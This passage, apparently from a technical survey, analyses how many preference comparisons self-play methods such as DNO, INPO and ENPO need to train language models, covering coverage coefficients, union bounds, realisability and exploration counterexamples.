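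$|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, and $c$ is a constant that the paper leaves unspecified. $R$ is the largest absolute value of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_t(y\mid x)\big)$ for any policy in the class and any response, and $C_t$ measures coverage. In this section $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, not the step. Because the left-hand side is a squared distance, halving the distance takes four times as many pairs.

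The bound limits how far the learned policy is from the exact update, not how far the policy moves in a round. If training changed nothing in the first round of the worked example with $\eta = 0.5$, the policy would not move, but the update error would be 0.046, the full size of the exact update's step. A round can also move the policy a long way with no update error if the target is far away.

$N$ counts pairs of responses, not calls to the judge. The theorem assumes that the algorithm knows the exact reward of each response. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related algorithm that has to estimate rewards, which it does by comparing each response once with each of $k$ fresh responses from the current policy. The standard error of each estimate is at most $0.5/\sqrt{k}$. With five comparisons per response, as in practical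 DNO, the error can reach 0.22, and reducing it to 0.05 can take 100 comparisons.

### From the sampled pairs to all pairs

For a pair $(y_1,y_2)$, the DNO loss compares the correct value $\sigma(\Delta_r)$ with the policy's prediction $\sigma(\Delta_\pi)$, where $\Delta_r$ is the difference in rewards and $\Delta_\pi$ is $\eta$ times the difference in log-ratios. If the policy class contains the update target, the policy with the lowest loss must predict every sampled pair perfectly, because the target does. But another policy could also fit all the sampled pairs by luck and be wrong elsewhere.

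Take one such policy, and let $m$ be its average squared prediction error over all the pairs that the round could have drawn. No squared error exceeds 1, so the policy must be wrong on at least a fraction $m$ of pairs. The chance that $N$ independent pairs miss all of its mistakes is at most $(1-m)^N \le e^{-mN}$. There are at most $|\Pi|$ such policies, so the chance that any policy with an error above $m$ fits the whole sample is at most $|\Pi|\,e^{-mN}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

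$$m = \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

This argument, called a union bound, makes the theorem's error bound depend on the size of the class, but only logarithmically. With a million candidate policies, $\delta = 0.01$ and 10,000 pairs, the average squared prediction error is at most 0.0018, and doubling the number of candidates barely changes this bound. Rosset and colleagues reach the same rate by citing standard results on cross-entropy loss, then using Pinsker's inequality to turn a small excess loss into a small squared error.

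The argument requires independent pairs sampled after $\pi_t$ is fixed. Practical DNO violates this by reusing pairs from earlier rounds, which have already influenced $\pi_t$, and by building several pairs from the same prompt. In the replication by Tsai and colleagues, the first round for Mistral 7B, a small open model, produced 63,978 pairs from about 21,300 prompts, so there were fewer independent observations than pairs.

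### From predictions to log-ratios

A small prediction error can hide a large error in the policy's probabilities, because $\sigma$ is nearly flat at its extremes. For instance, $\sigma(4)$ and $\sigma(6)$ differ by less than 0.016. The limit $R$ on the log-ratios keeps predictions away from the flattest part of the curve. Since $\Delta_r$ lies between −1 and 1 and $\Delta_\pi$ between $-2\eta R$ and $2\eta R$,

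$$|\Delta_r-\Delta_\pi| \;\le\; \frac{2\eta R}{1-\sigma(1)}\;\big|\sigma(\Delta_r)-\sigma(\Delta_\pi)\big|$$

where $1-\sigma(1)\approx 0.27$. The paper has $\eta R$ in place of $2\eta R$, which affects only the constant. It also omits a condition: the inequality can fail when $2\eta R$ is below about 1.6. In that case the multiplier is about 6 whatever the value of $R$, and the final bound contains $1/\eta$ instead of $R$.

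This correction matters when $\eta$ is small. The log-ratios of the update target never exceed $1/\eta$ in absolute value, so one could remove every policy whose log-ratios exceed this limit from the class without losing the target. But making $R$ much smaller than $1/\eta$ brings no benefit. The factor $R^2$ is therefore at least of order $1/\eta^2$, which is 4 at $\eta = 0.5$ and a million at SPPO's setting of $\eta = 0.001$.

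$R$ can also be large because it refers to whole responses. If training raises the probability of every token in a 500-token response by 1%, the response's log-ratio is about 5, which contributes a factor of about 25 to the bound. Rosset and colleagues note that developers can at least measure and control log-ratios. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, control them in a related method by clipping them inside the loss.

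The same inequality shows why multiplying all rewards by a large number $c$, as practical DNO does to justify the DPO loss, can require many more pairs. The denominator becomes $1-\sigma(c)$, which shrinks exponentially as $c$ grows. Raising $c$ from 1 to 10 multiplies the worst-case number of pairs by about 35 million. The increase is this large only for pairs whose rewards differ by the full range of 1, but it shows why Rosset and colleagues keep $c$ moderate.

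### From log-ratios to total variation

The error in the log-probability of a response is $g(y) = \log\big(\tilde\pi_{t+1}(y)/\pi_{t+1}(y)\big)$. The formula for the update target implies $\Delta_r - \Delta_\pi = \eta\,\big(g(y_1)-g(y_2)\big)$. Dividing this equation by $\eta$ converts the bound from the previous two steps into a bound on the average of $\big(g(y_1)-g(y_2)\big)^2$ over the distribution that supplied the training pairs.

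To bound the total variation distance, the proof needs this average for a different kind of pair, with $y_1$ drawn from the target and $y_2$ from the learned policy. The coverage coefficient $C_t$ is the ratio of the two averages:

$$C_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\tilde\pi_{t+1},\;y_2\sim\pi_{t+1}}\big[(g(y_1)-g(y_2))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\mu_1,\;y_2\sim\mu_2}\big[(g(y_1)-g(y_2))^2\big]}$$

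where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the policies that wrote the training responses, and both averages also run over prompts. In the formal version of the theorem, $C_t$ is the largest such ratio for any policy that training might produce, so it does not depend on the sample.

Expanding the square in the numerator gives the average of $g^2$ under the target, plus the average of $g^2$ under the learned policy, minus twice the product of the two averages of $g$. The average of $g$ is $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})$ under the target and $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\tilde\pi_{t+1})$ under the learned policy. Their product is never positive, so the numerator is at least the sum of the two averages of $g^2$.

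The last step uses the inequality $|p-q| \le \tfrac12(p+q)\,|\log(p/q)|$, which holds for positive $p$ and $q$. Summing it over all responses shows that the averages of $|g|$ under the target and under the learned policy add up to at least $4\,\mathrm{TV}$. The corresponding averages of $g^2$ therefore add up to at least $8\,\mathrm{TV}^2$. Combining the steps gives the theorem with $c \approx 7$ when the rewards are exact and $R$ is at least about $0.8/\eta$.

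### Why the responses should come from the current policy

The coverage coefficient $C_t$ is at most the largest value of $\tilde\pi_{t+1}(y)/\mu_1(y)$ times the largest value of $\pi_{t+1}(y)/\mu_2(y)$. It can be very large if the new policy favours a response that the training data almost never contain. Ideally, the training pairs would come from the target itself.

One can sample from the target by rejection sampling, which draws responses from $\pi_t$ and keeps each response $y$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(r_t(y)/\eta)$, but this takes many draws. Rosset and colleagues estimate that the discarded draws would roughly cancel the reduction in samples from better coverage. They conclude that sampling directly from $\pi_t$ is about as efficient, and it also supplies the opponents needed to estimate the rewards.

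When both responses are sampled from $\pi_t$, coverage depends on the size of the update. The target raises a response's probability by at most a factor of $e^{1/(2\eta)}$. If the same limit holds for the learned policy, $C_t$ is at most $e^{1/\eta}$. This worst-case bound is 1.2 at $\eta = 5$, 7.4 at $\eta = 0.5$ and 22,000 at $\eta = 0.1$. In the worked example at $\eta = 0.5$, the target raises probabilities by a factor of at most 1.14, so $C_t$ is at most about 1.3 if the learned policy is close to the target. Rosset and colleagues expect $C_t$ to be moderate in practice because fine-tuning seldom changes a language model drastically, but they do not measure it.

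Adding a teacher model's responses does little harm to coverage as long as many pairs still come from the current policy. Five responses from the policy and one from the teacher form 15 pairs, of which 10 contain only the policy's responses. The average in the denominator of $C_t$ is then at least two thirds of what it would be without the teacher, so $C_t$ rises by a factor of at most 1.5. Filtering changes these proportions. In Tsai and colleagues' first Mistral round, 70% of the selected pairs included the teacher's response, and the remaining pairs were no longer a random sample from the policy.

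Huang and colleagues give an example in which poor coverage can make DPO fail even when it chooses between only two policies. A dataset contains $n$ comparisons of responses from a reference policy that gives answer $a_0$ half the time, $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and $a_3$ otherwise. The true rewards are 1 for $a_1$, 0.5 for $a_0$ and zero for the others. The only alternative in the class corresponds to the same rewards with those of $a_1$ and $a_2$ swapped. For large $n$, there is a 13% chance that neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ appears in the data, in which case the data cannot distinguish the two possibilities. If DPO then selects the wrong one with penalty $\tau = 1/(2\log n)$, the learned policy gives $a_2$, whose true reward is zero, about half the time, and more often if the penalty is smaller.

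Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which lets the probability of a response grow by a factor exponential in $1/\tau$. They add a penalty based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which penalises large probability ratios much more heavily, so the factor grows only in proportion to $1/\tau$. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise text from a fixed dataset. Cutting $\tau$ from 0.05 to 0.005 reduced DPO's win rate against a baseline from 56% to 15% after one pass over the data, while the modified method's win rate fell only from 57% to 51%. Self-play is less prone to this failure because it draws new responses every round, but its data are still fixed within each round.

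### When the class does not contain the target

The assumption that $\Pi$ contains the update target is called realisability. Rosset and colleagues assume it for every policy a round might start from. A finite class generally cannot strictly meet this requirement, because exact updates usually keep producing new policies. Nan and colleagues therefore weaken it for their penalised game, requiring only that the class contain the targets of policies that are still some distance from equilibrium.

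The assumption is hard for a language model to satisfy even in a single round. The target multiplies the probability of each complete response by a function of its win rate, but the network generates one token at a time, so to match the target it must weight each possible next token by how well the finished response is likely to do against $\pi_t$. This may be easy for qualities visible early, such as tone, and very hard for a long calculation whose result depends on a later step.

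If the class lacks the target, the loss leads training to the best available substitute. A standard extension of the argument replaces the bound with

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{TV}^2\big] \;\lesssim\; C_t R^2\left(\varepsilon_\Pi + \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is the smallest excess loss of any policy in the class, averaged over all pairs, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. More data do not reduce $\varepsilon_\Pi$, and poor coverage magnifies it. In the worked example, suppose the class contained only the uniform starting policy and one that answers C 90% of the time. The uniform policy fits the rewards better, so training would stay there with an update error of 0.046, however many pairs it used.

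The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss in the whole class. Tsai and colleagues make one pass over each round's pairs, using a practical loss that has no minimum on any single pair. They list the margin filter, noisy ratings and the small number of responses per prompt as further sources of error, and state that the guarantee does not apply to the practical procedure.

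### Does the learned policy still beat its predecessor?

Let $\gamma$ be the margin by which the exact update's win rate against $\pi_t$ exceeds one half. The update error can lower that win rate by no more than its own average over prompts, so

$$P(\pi_{t+1}\succ\pi_t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \gamma - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{t+1},\tilde\pi_{t+1})\big]$$

The learned policy therefore beats its predecessor whenever the average update error is smaller than $\gamma$. The average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance, so up to the constant it is enough to have

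$$N > \frac{C_t\,R^2\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\gamma^2}$$

For a margin of 0.02, the formula gives $2{,}500\,C_t R^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ pairs. With $C_t = R = 1$, a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 46,000 pairs, or about 320,000 with the constant of 7. Rosset and colleagues used 100,000 prompts per round in their largest run, so these numbers would be feasible if the policy class were that small. The condition is also conservative, because moving probability between two responses with similar rewards hardly affects the win rate.

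Raising $\eta$ does not reduce the requirement as much as one might hope. A larger penalty brings the target closer to $\pi_t$, and a class trimmed to suitable policies then has $R$ of about $1/\eta$, so the error bound falls in proportion to $1/\eta$. But for large $\eta$ the winning margin is about $V/\eta$, where $V$ is the variance of the rewards under $\pi_t$. The two effects cancel, and the condition becomes roughly

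$$N > \frac{C_t\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{V^2}$$

If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, $V$ is 0.04 and $1/V^2$ is 625. If the responses are so similar that the standard deviation is 0.05, $1/V^2$ is 160,000. Improvement is therefore hard to guarantee when a policy's responses are all about equally good. A small $\eta$ does not solve this, because the worst-case $C_t$ then grows exponentially.

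### What the measured step reveals

By the triangle inequality, the learned policy's step is at most the exact update's step plus the update error, and at least the difference between the two. At $\eta = 5$, the exact update's step is at most 0.05, so with an update error of 0.02, the learned policy's step is at most 0.07.

Developers can also use the inequality in reverse, because they can measure the step without knowing the target. The total variation distance between two policies is the average of $\max\big(0,\,1-\pi_{t+1}(y)/\pi_t(y)\big)$ over responses drawn from $\pi_t$, and developers can compute these probabilities from the two models. If a round at $\eta = 5$ moves the policy by 0.30, the update error must be at least 0.25. A small measured step doesn't show that the error is small, since training may have stopped too early. The test also fails at the small values of $\eta$ used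 in most published runs, where the limit on the exact step exceeds 1.

### How many policies can a network represent?

A model with 7 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has $2^{16}$ possible values for each parameter. The natural logarithm of the number of settings is

$$\log|\Pi| = 7\times10^9 \times 16 \times \log 2 \approx 7.8\times10^{10}$$

Tsai and colleagues' Mistral runs produced between 27,261 and 63,978 new pairs per round. Even with $C_t = R = 1$ and no constant, the bound for 64,000 pairs is about 1.2 million, on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The failure probability hardly matters, since $\delta = 0.01$ adds only 4.6 to the logarithm. The next table shows how the result changes with a smaller class, again with $C_t = R = 1$ and without the constant or $\delta$. The third column gives the error as the square root of the average squared distance.

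| Policy class | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert$ | Error guaranteed by 64,000 pairs | Pairs needed for an error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion 16-bit parameters | $7.8\times10^{10}$ | none | $1.9\times10^{14}$ |
| 7 million 16-bit parameters | $7.8\times10^{7}$ | none | $1.9\times10^{11}$ |
| 1,000 16-bit parameters | 11,090 | 0.42 | 28 million |
| 100 16-bit parameters | 1,109 | 0.13 | 2.8 million |
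| 1 million candidate policies | 13.8 | 0.015 | 35,000 |

Counting every setting is wasteful because many settings produce almost the same behaviour. A *covering number* is the smallest number of policies needed for every policy in the class to be close to at least one of them. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses covering numbers for language models, and treats two policies as close if their log-probabilities for every token differ by at most $\varepsilon$ after any prompt and any partial response. Rosset and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, remark that their proofs extend to infinite classes, and a covering number is one way to extend them.

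For a large network, using a covering number reduces $\log|\Pi|$ only slightly. If a thousand values of each parameter were enough instead of 65,536, each parameter would contribute 6.9 instead of 11.1, and the total would still be about 48 billion. Longer responses also require more precision, because errors in token log-probabilities add up. To match the log-probability of a 1,000-token response within 0.01, the policy must match each token's log-probability within 0.00001.

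One can also count policies by their behaviour on a finite set of prompts. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) uses covers in which two policies are close if they make the same choice on most prompts. It notes that covering numbers are controlled for classes with a bounded VC dimension (a standard measure of how many patterns a class can fit), including networks with a fixed architecture. A network's VC dimension can still be large, because it typically grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters.

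Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of trainable parameters by freezing the model's large weight matrices and training only adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to the frozen ones. Tsai and colleagues used adapters of rank 16, which is the dimension the two thin matrices share. For Mistral 7B, this leaves about 7 million to 42 million trainable parameters, depending on how many of the model's matrices have an adapter. Since $\pi_t$ stays fixed during the round, only the adapters count towards the size of the class, so $\log|\Pi|$ falls by a factor of about 170 to 1,000. The bound is still vacuous, and a smaller class is less likely to contain the update target.

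A larger reduction is possible if training effectively uses only a few directions of change. The union bound can give each policy its own weight $w(\pi)$, chosen before seeing the data, with weights that sum to 1. This replaces $\log|\Pi|$ with $\log\big(1/w(\pi_{t+1})\big)$. If simple changes to $\pi_t$ have high weight, a policy that results from a simple change has a strong guarantee even when $\Pi$ is enormous. The term that replaces $\log|\Pi|$ is then the number of bits needed to describe the change, times $\log 2$.

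The requirement is still severe. With 64,000 pairs and $C_t = R = 1$, the whole update must be describable in about 3 kilobytes to guarantee an error of at most 0.5, and in 37 bits to guarantee at most 0.02. An adapter with 7 million 16-bit parameters takes up 14 megabytes. It may be highly compressible, but none of these works shows that a round of self-play produces an update that can be compressed that far.

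The error may be small even when the bound is vacuous, because counting arguments of this kind give vacuous bounds for neural networks in general, including many that perform well on new data. A developer cannot use the theorem to work out how many pairs to collect. It is more useful as a guide to what makes the error grow, namely extreme updates, responses missing from the data and a policy class that does not contain the target.

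### Do the errors add up from round to round?

Theorem 1 covers one round, which starts from whatever policy the previous round produced. Rosset and colleagues expect the errors simply to add to the average policy's duality gap, but this remains unproved.

The convergence proof for the average policy tracks $\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_t)$ for an arbitrary opponent $\pi'$. When the learned policy misses its target, each round adds an extra term to the sum:

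$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\left[\log\frac{\tilde\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_{t+1}(y)}\right]$$

This is the average error in log-probability on the opponent's responses, whereas Theorem 1 controls the error only on responses typical of the target and the learned policy. If training nearly eliminates a rare response that the opponent often gives, the total variation distance barely changes, but the extra term can be as large as $\eta$ times the largest possible log-ratio. A guarantee for the whole procedure therefore needs data that also cover the responses of possible opponents.

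## How many comparisons does the whole procedure need?

The single-round bound for DNO does not imply a guarantee for a whole training run, but such guarantees exist for related algorithms. Many of these algorithms first fit a preference function $\hat P$ to the comparisons and then look for the equilibrium of the fitted game. The number of comparisons they need depends heavily on whether developers collect all the data in advance or choose new comparisons during training.

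### Covering the Nash policy is not enough

When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a fixed dataset only has to cover the responses of one good policy. The $\chi^2$ method of Huang and colleagues then learns a policy nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. They prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee under general preferences.

One theorem describes two games that differ only in the preference function. In both, the policy that supplied the data gives every response at least half the probability that some Nash policy gives it. Even if the algorithm is given both candidate preference functions in advance, its expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in at least one of the games, however many comparisons it uses. Payoffs in these games run from −1 to 1, so the best opponent wins at least 53% of the time.

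For example, a dataset might compare only answers A and B, each sampled half the time, with a judge that has no preference between them. A third answer, C, never appears. In the first game, C beats B every time but beats A only a quarter of the time, so always answering A is a Nash policy. In the second game, A and B swap roles, and always answering B is a Nash policy. The data cover both Nash policies, but the recorded verdicts are coin flips in either game, so no number of them can show which game is the real one. Even the safest policy, which gives each answer a third of the time, loses to C in 58% of comparisons in both games.

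The Bradley–Terry model rules this example out. If A and B tie, they have equal scores, and C must do equally well against both.

### Covering every possible opponent

Qiwen Cui and Simon Du identified the missing condition in 2022. The data must cover not only the Nash policy against itself but also the Nash policy against every policy an opponent might switch to. This is called *unilateral coverage*, because only one player deviates. Huang and colleagues measure it by

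$$C_{\mathrm{uni}} = \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{x,\,y,\,y'}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}$$

when the reference policy writes both responses in each pair. The coefficient is the largest factor by which a pair can be more likely in a game against $\pi^*$ than in the data. In the example it is infinite, because C never appears. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes unilateral coverage as both necessary and sufficient for meaningful guarantees in zero-sum games.

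Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that works under this condition. It fits a preference function to $n$ labelled pairs by least squares, then runs self-play on $m$ unlabelled pairs, using the fitted function as the judge. A penalty that combines $\chi^2$ and KL divergence keeps the policy near the reference. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\bar\pi) \;\lesssim\; C_{\mathrm{uni}}\left(\frac{V\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\sqrt m} + \frac{\log(|\Pi||\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

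where $\mathcal{P}$ is the class of candidate preference functions and $V$ limits the differences in reward that a policy can represent. Only the second term depends on the number of judgements. Halving it takes four times as many, and the logarithm is outside the square root, so doubling $\log|\Pi|$ can also quadruple the requirement. The theorem needs many training rounds too. With 64,000 labelled pairs, $V = 2$ and 256,000 unlabelled pairs, the prescribed number is 32,000.

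For language models, $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ can be extremely large. If the class contains a policy that always gives one 100-token response, and each token has probability 1/2 under the reference policy, then $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ is at least $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. A second form of the theorem partly avoids this problem. It replaces $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ with any limit $C$ on the $\chi^2$ divergence of opponents from the reference policy, and adds a term for how much better opponents outside the limit could do. The bound is then useful if some opponent close to the reference policy does almost as well as the best one. Unilateral coverage is necessary only in the sense that some games cannot be learned without it.

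Coverage can also take account of generalisation. In Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, the coefficient compares the error of a fitted preference function on the relevant pairs with its error on the data. A response need not appear in the dataset if the verdicts on other responses determine how it would fare. Their algorithm keeps every preference function that fits the data well and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. This caution is called pessimism. With coverage coefficient $C$, the best opponent's penalised win rate exceeds one half by at most

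$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

With a million candidate functions and $\delta = 0.01$, an excess of 0.05 requires about 236,000 comparisons times $C$.

Ye and colleagues doubt that $C$ is small in practice. They cite an RLHF run in which the average ratio between a response's new and old probabilities exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. They also found an average KL divergence of 456 between Gemma 7B and Gemma 2B, two models of the same family, so data from one would be a poor substitute for data from the other. These figures make it unwise to rely on a fixed dataset, but they describe probabilities of whole responses, so they do not rule out a preference function that generalises well.

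### How a reference penalty speeds up learning

The excess in that bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$. For the penalised game, *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) proves a rate of $1/n$ without pessimism. The algorithm fits $\hat P$ by least squares and outputs the equilibrium $\hat\pi$ of the fitted game.

The improvement comes from the formula for the best penalised reply. Under the fitted function, $\hat\pi$ is the best reply to itself, so it is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(\hat P(y\succ\hat\pi)/\tau)$. The true best reply $\pi'$ has the same form with $P$ in place of $\hat P$. Let $g$ be the largest error in any response's estimated win rate against $\hat\pi$. The exponents then differ by at most $g/\tau$, and Hoeffding's lemma gives $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi') \le g^2/(2\tau^2)$. The opponent's gain from switching to $\pi'$ is $\tau$ times this divergence, so

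$$P_\tau(\pi'\succ\hat\pi) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \frac{g^2}{2\tau}$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, an error of 0.05 in the win rates lets the opponent gain at most 0.0125, compared with up to 0.05 without the penalty. With least squares, the average squared error on the data falls as $1/n$. The penalty makes the gap proportional to a squared error, so the gap also falls as $1/n$.

But $g$ concerns comparisons with $\hat\pi$, which nobody knows when the data are collected. Unilateral coverage controls a different quantity, the largest error $e$ in a response's win rate against the true equilibrium $\pi^*_\tau$. To connect the two, subtract the equilibrium equations for $P$ and $\hat P$, as in the proof that the equilibrium is unique. This shows that the total variation distance between $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*_\tau$ is at most $e/(2\tau)$, and therefore that $g \le (1+1/\tau)\,e$. Putting this into the previous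 bound introduces a factor of order $1/\tau^3$. In the notation used here, the theorem of Zhang, Chen and Jiang is

$$\mathrm{DualGap}_\tau(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \left(\frac1\tau + \frac1{\tau^3}\right)\frac{C_{\mathrm{uni}}\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\mathrm{DualGap}_\tau$ is the duality gap of the penalised game.

Ignoring constants, the faster bound is smaller than the $1/\sqrt n$ bound only if $n$ exceeds $C_{\mathrm{uni}}\log|\mathcal{P}|/\tau^6$. The factor $1/\tau^6$ is a million at $\tau = 0.1$ and a trillion at $\tau = 0.01$. The faster rate also loses its advantage if the aim is to solve the original game. To reach a gap of $\epsilon$ in that game, $\tau$ must shrink in proportion to $\epsilon$, and $n$ must then grow as $1/\epsilon^4$. The algorithm of Huang and colleagues, which targets the original game directly, needs $n$ to grow only as $1/\epsilon^2$.

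Finding the equilibrium of the fitted game requires no further judgements. Zhang, Chen and Jiang use self-play with INPO's update and prove that $T$ updates add an error of order $1/(\tau\sqrt T)$ for the latest policy. The faster contraction described earlier applies to any preference function whose values for the two orderings of a pair sum to 1, including a fitted one, so a few hundred exact updates may be enough at $\tau = 0.1$. The main difficulty is therefore the data. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the $1/n$ rate to games with several moves, where earlier methods for fixed datasets had rates of $1/\sqrt n$.

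### Choosing comparisons during training

If new comparisons can be collected during training, the initial data does not have to cover every opponent. Ye and colleagues use two policies in each round. The main policy is the penalised equilibrium of the preference function fitted so far. They choose the second, called the enhancer, to be an opponent against which the main policy's win rate is still uncertain. The judge compares one response from each policy, and the next round refits the preference function to all the data.

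The proof relies on a limit to how often the data can be uninformative. For each round, the possible error in the win rate between the two current policies is divided by the error on all previous pairs. The *eluder coefficient* $d$ bounds the sum of the squares of these ratios, each capped at 1, so after $T = 2d$ rounds at least one squared ratio must be 1/2 or less. In that round, the possible error in the win rate is small even against the most uncertain opponent, so the main policy is close to the equilibrium.

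For an excess of $\epsilon$, each round needs $18\,T\log(2T|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ comparisons. With $d = 10$, a million candidate functions, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the procedure needs 20 rounds of 3.2 million comparisons, or 64 million in total. A fixed dataset would need more than that if its coverage coefficient exceeded about 270, which is far smaller than $e^{25}$. The theorem does not identify the successful round, so developers need extra comparisons to select it. The bound does not contain $\tau$ or $|\Pi|$, but the algorithm must solve a game exactly and find the most uncertain opponent among all policies.

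*Greedy sampling* is simpler because it has no enhancer. Each round fits a preference function, computes its penalised equilibrium and draws both responses from that policy. Some exploration still takes place because win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the equilibrium formula gives every response at least $e^{-1/\tau}$ times its reference probability. But this minimum is only about $1/22{,}000$ of the reference probability at $\tau = 0.1$ and $10^{-43}$ at $\tau = 0.01$.

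In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) analyse greedy sampling when each response has $d$ known features. An unknown matrix combines the features of two responses, and a fixed function turns the result into a probability. This model can represent cycles. For example, it can represent any game with three responses using a matrix of rank 2.

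Their result bounds regret, which here means the sum over rounds of the best opponent's penalised excess over one half. The opponent can change from round to round. Up to smaller logarithmic factors, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most the smaller of

$$\frac{d^4(\log T)^2}{\tau\,C_{\min}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d^2\sqrt{\frac{T}{C_{\min}}}$$

where $C_{\min}$ measures how evenly the available responses cover the possible combinations of features. If regret grows only logarithmically, the average excess falls almost as fast as $1/T$. The reason is again that the excess is proportional to a squared error, and Lee and colleagues show that this holds for any strongly convex penalty, not only KL divergence. With 100 features, however, $d^4$ is 100 million. A second algorithm first gathers comparisons and then commits to one policy. It replaces the powers of $d$ with a much smaller dependence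 on the rank, but its regret grows as $\sqrt T$.

Nan and colleagues point out that existing logarithmic bounds for greedy sampling still contain a factor exponential in $1/\tau$ when the penalty is a KL divergence. This factor comes from the very small lower bound on the probabilities.

### A response that training almost never finds

Nan and colleagues prove that INPO itself can need exponentially many comparisons. Their counterexample has one prompt and three responses, where $a$ always beats $b$, $b$ always beats $c$, and $a$ and $c$ tie. The reference policy gives $a$ and $c$ a probability of $e^{-1/(4\tau)}$ each and gives $b$ the remaining probability.

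At $\tau = 0.01$, that probability is about one in 72 billion. The penalised equilibrium is still very different from the reference policy. Solving the equilibrium equation gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of about 0.78, 0.01 and 0.21. An opponent that always answers $a$ beats the reference policy almost every time. Its penalty is only $\tau\log(e^{1/(4\tau)}) = 1/4$, so it still gains 1/4 over an even chance. The counterexample makes the good response rarer as $\tau$ falls because a weaker penalty allows the equilibrium to use rarer responses.

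INPO starts from the reference policy, so nearly every pair it samples is $b$ against $b$. The loss depends on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, which is zero for every policy when the responses are identical. Until $a$ or $c$ appears in a sample, the loss is constant, so the reference policy still minimises it and the next round starts from the same policy.

A pair contains $a$ or $c$ with probability of about $4e^{-1/(4\tau)}$. The expected number of pairs before this happens is therefore about $e^{1/(4\tau)}/4$.

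| $\tau$ | Reference probability of $a$ | Expected pairs before $a$ or $c$ appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 148 | 37 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 268,000 | 67,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 72 billion | 18 billion |

With $n$ pairs in each round, if $4n(T+1) \le \delta\,e^{1/(4\tau)}$, the duality gap stays above a fixed positive value in all $T$ rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$. This value depends on $\tau$ but not on $T$. It is about 0.09 at $\tau = 0.01$ and shrinks as $\tau$ decreases, because the proof uses only one opponent, the equilibrium policy. Against an opponent that always answers $a$, the gap in the penalised game stays near 1/2 for any small $\tau$.

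The same problem would affect SPPO or repeated DPO, since neither can learn about a response it never samples. Drawing $n$ responses and keeping the best helps very little, because it multiplies the probability of any given response by at most $n$. With $n = 8$, the probability of $a$ would still be only about one in 9 billion. The practical version of Ye and colleagues' enhancer has the same weakness, because it is a best-of-$n$ sampler.

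It is unclear how often real training resembles this example. A language model can generalise from other prompts and raise the probability of $a$ before ever producing it, whereas the proof has only one prompt and a set of unrelated responses. But the penalties in use are small enough for concern. Nan and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.0025 or less in their training runs, which makes $e^{1/(4\tau)}$ at least $10^{43}$.

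### Exploring on purpose

Exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), the remedy that Nan and colleagues propose, adds a separate explorer policy. Each round has three steps:

1. The algorithm collects pairs that contain one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer. It estimates the win rate of every response collected so far against the current policy, using fresh opponents.
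2. It fits the next policy to these win rates with a squared loss like INPO's. An extra term raises the probability of the current policy's own responses, which keeps the new policy close to the old one.
3. It chooses a new explorer, looking for responses on which the new policy could still disagree strongly with some other policy in the class, relative to how far the existing pairs limit such disagreement.

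In the counterexample, pairs of $b$ against $b$ do not limit disagreement about $a$. Some policies in the class often answer $a$, so the third step would choose an explorer that does so, and $a$ would soon appear in the data. The method can find a rare response only if some policy in the class gives it often.

The analysis assumes the weaker form of realisability described earlier, and that log-ratios between policies are at most of order $1/\tau$. For small $\tau$, and up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the regret bound in Theorem 3.3 is then

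$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\tau^2}\,\sqrt{S\,T}$$

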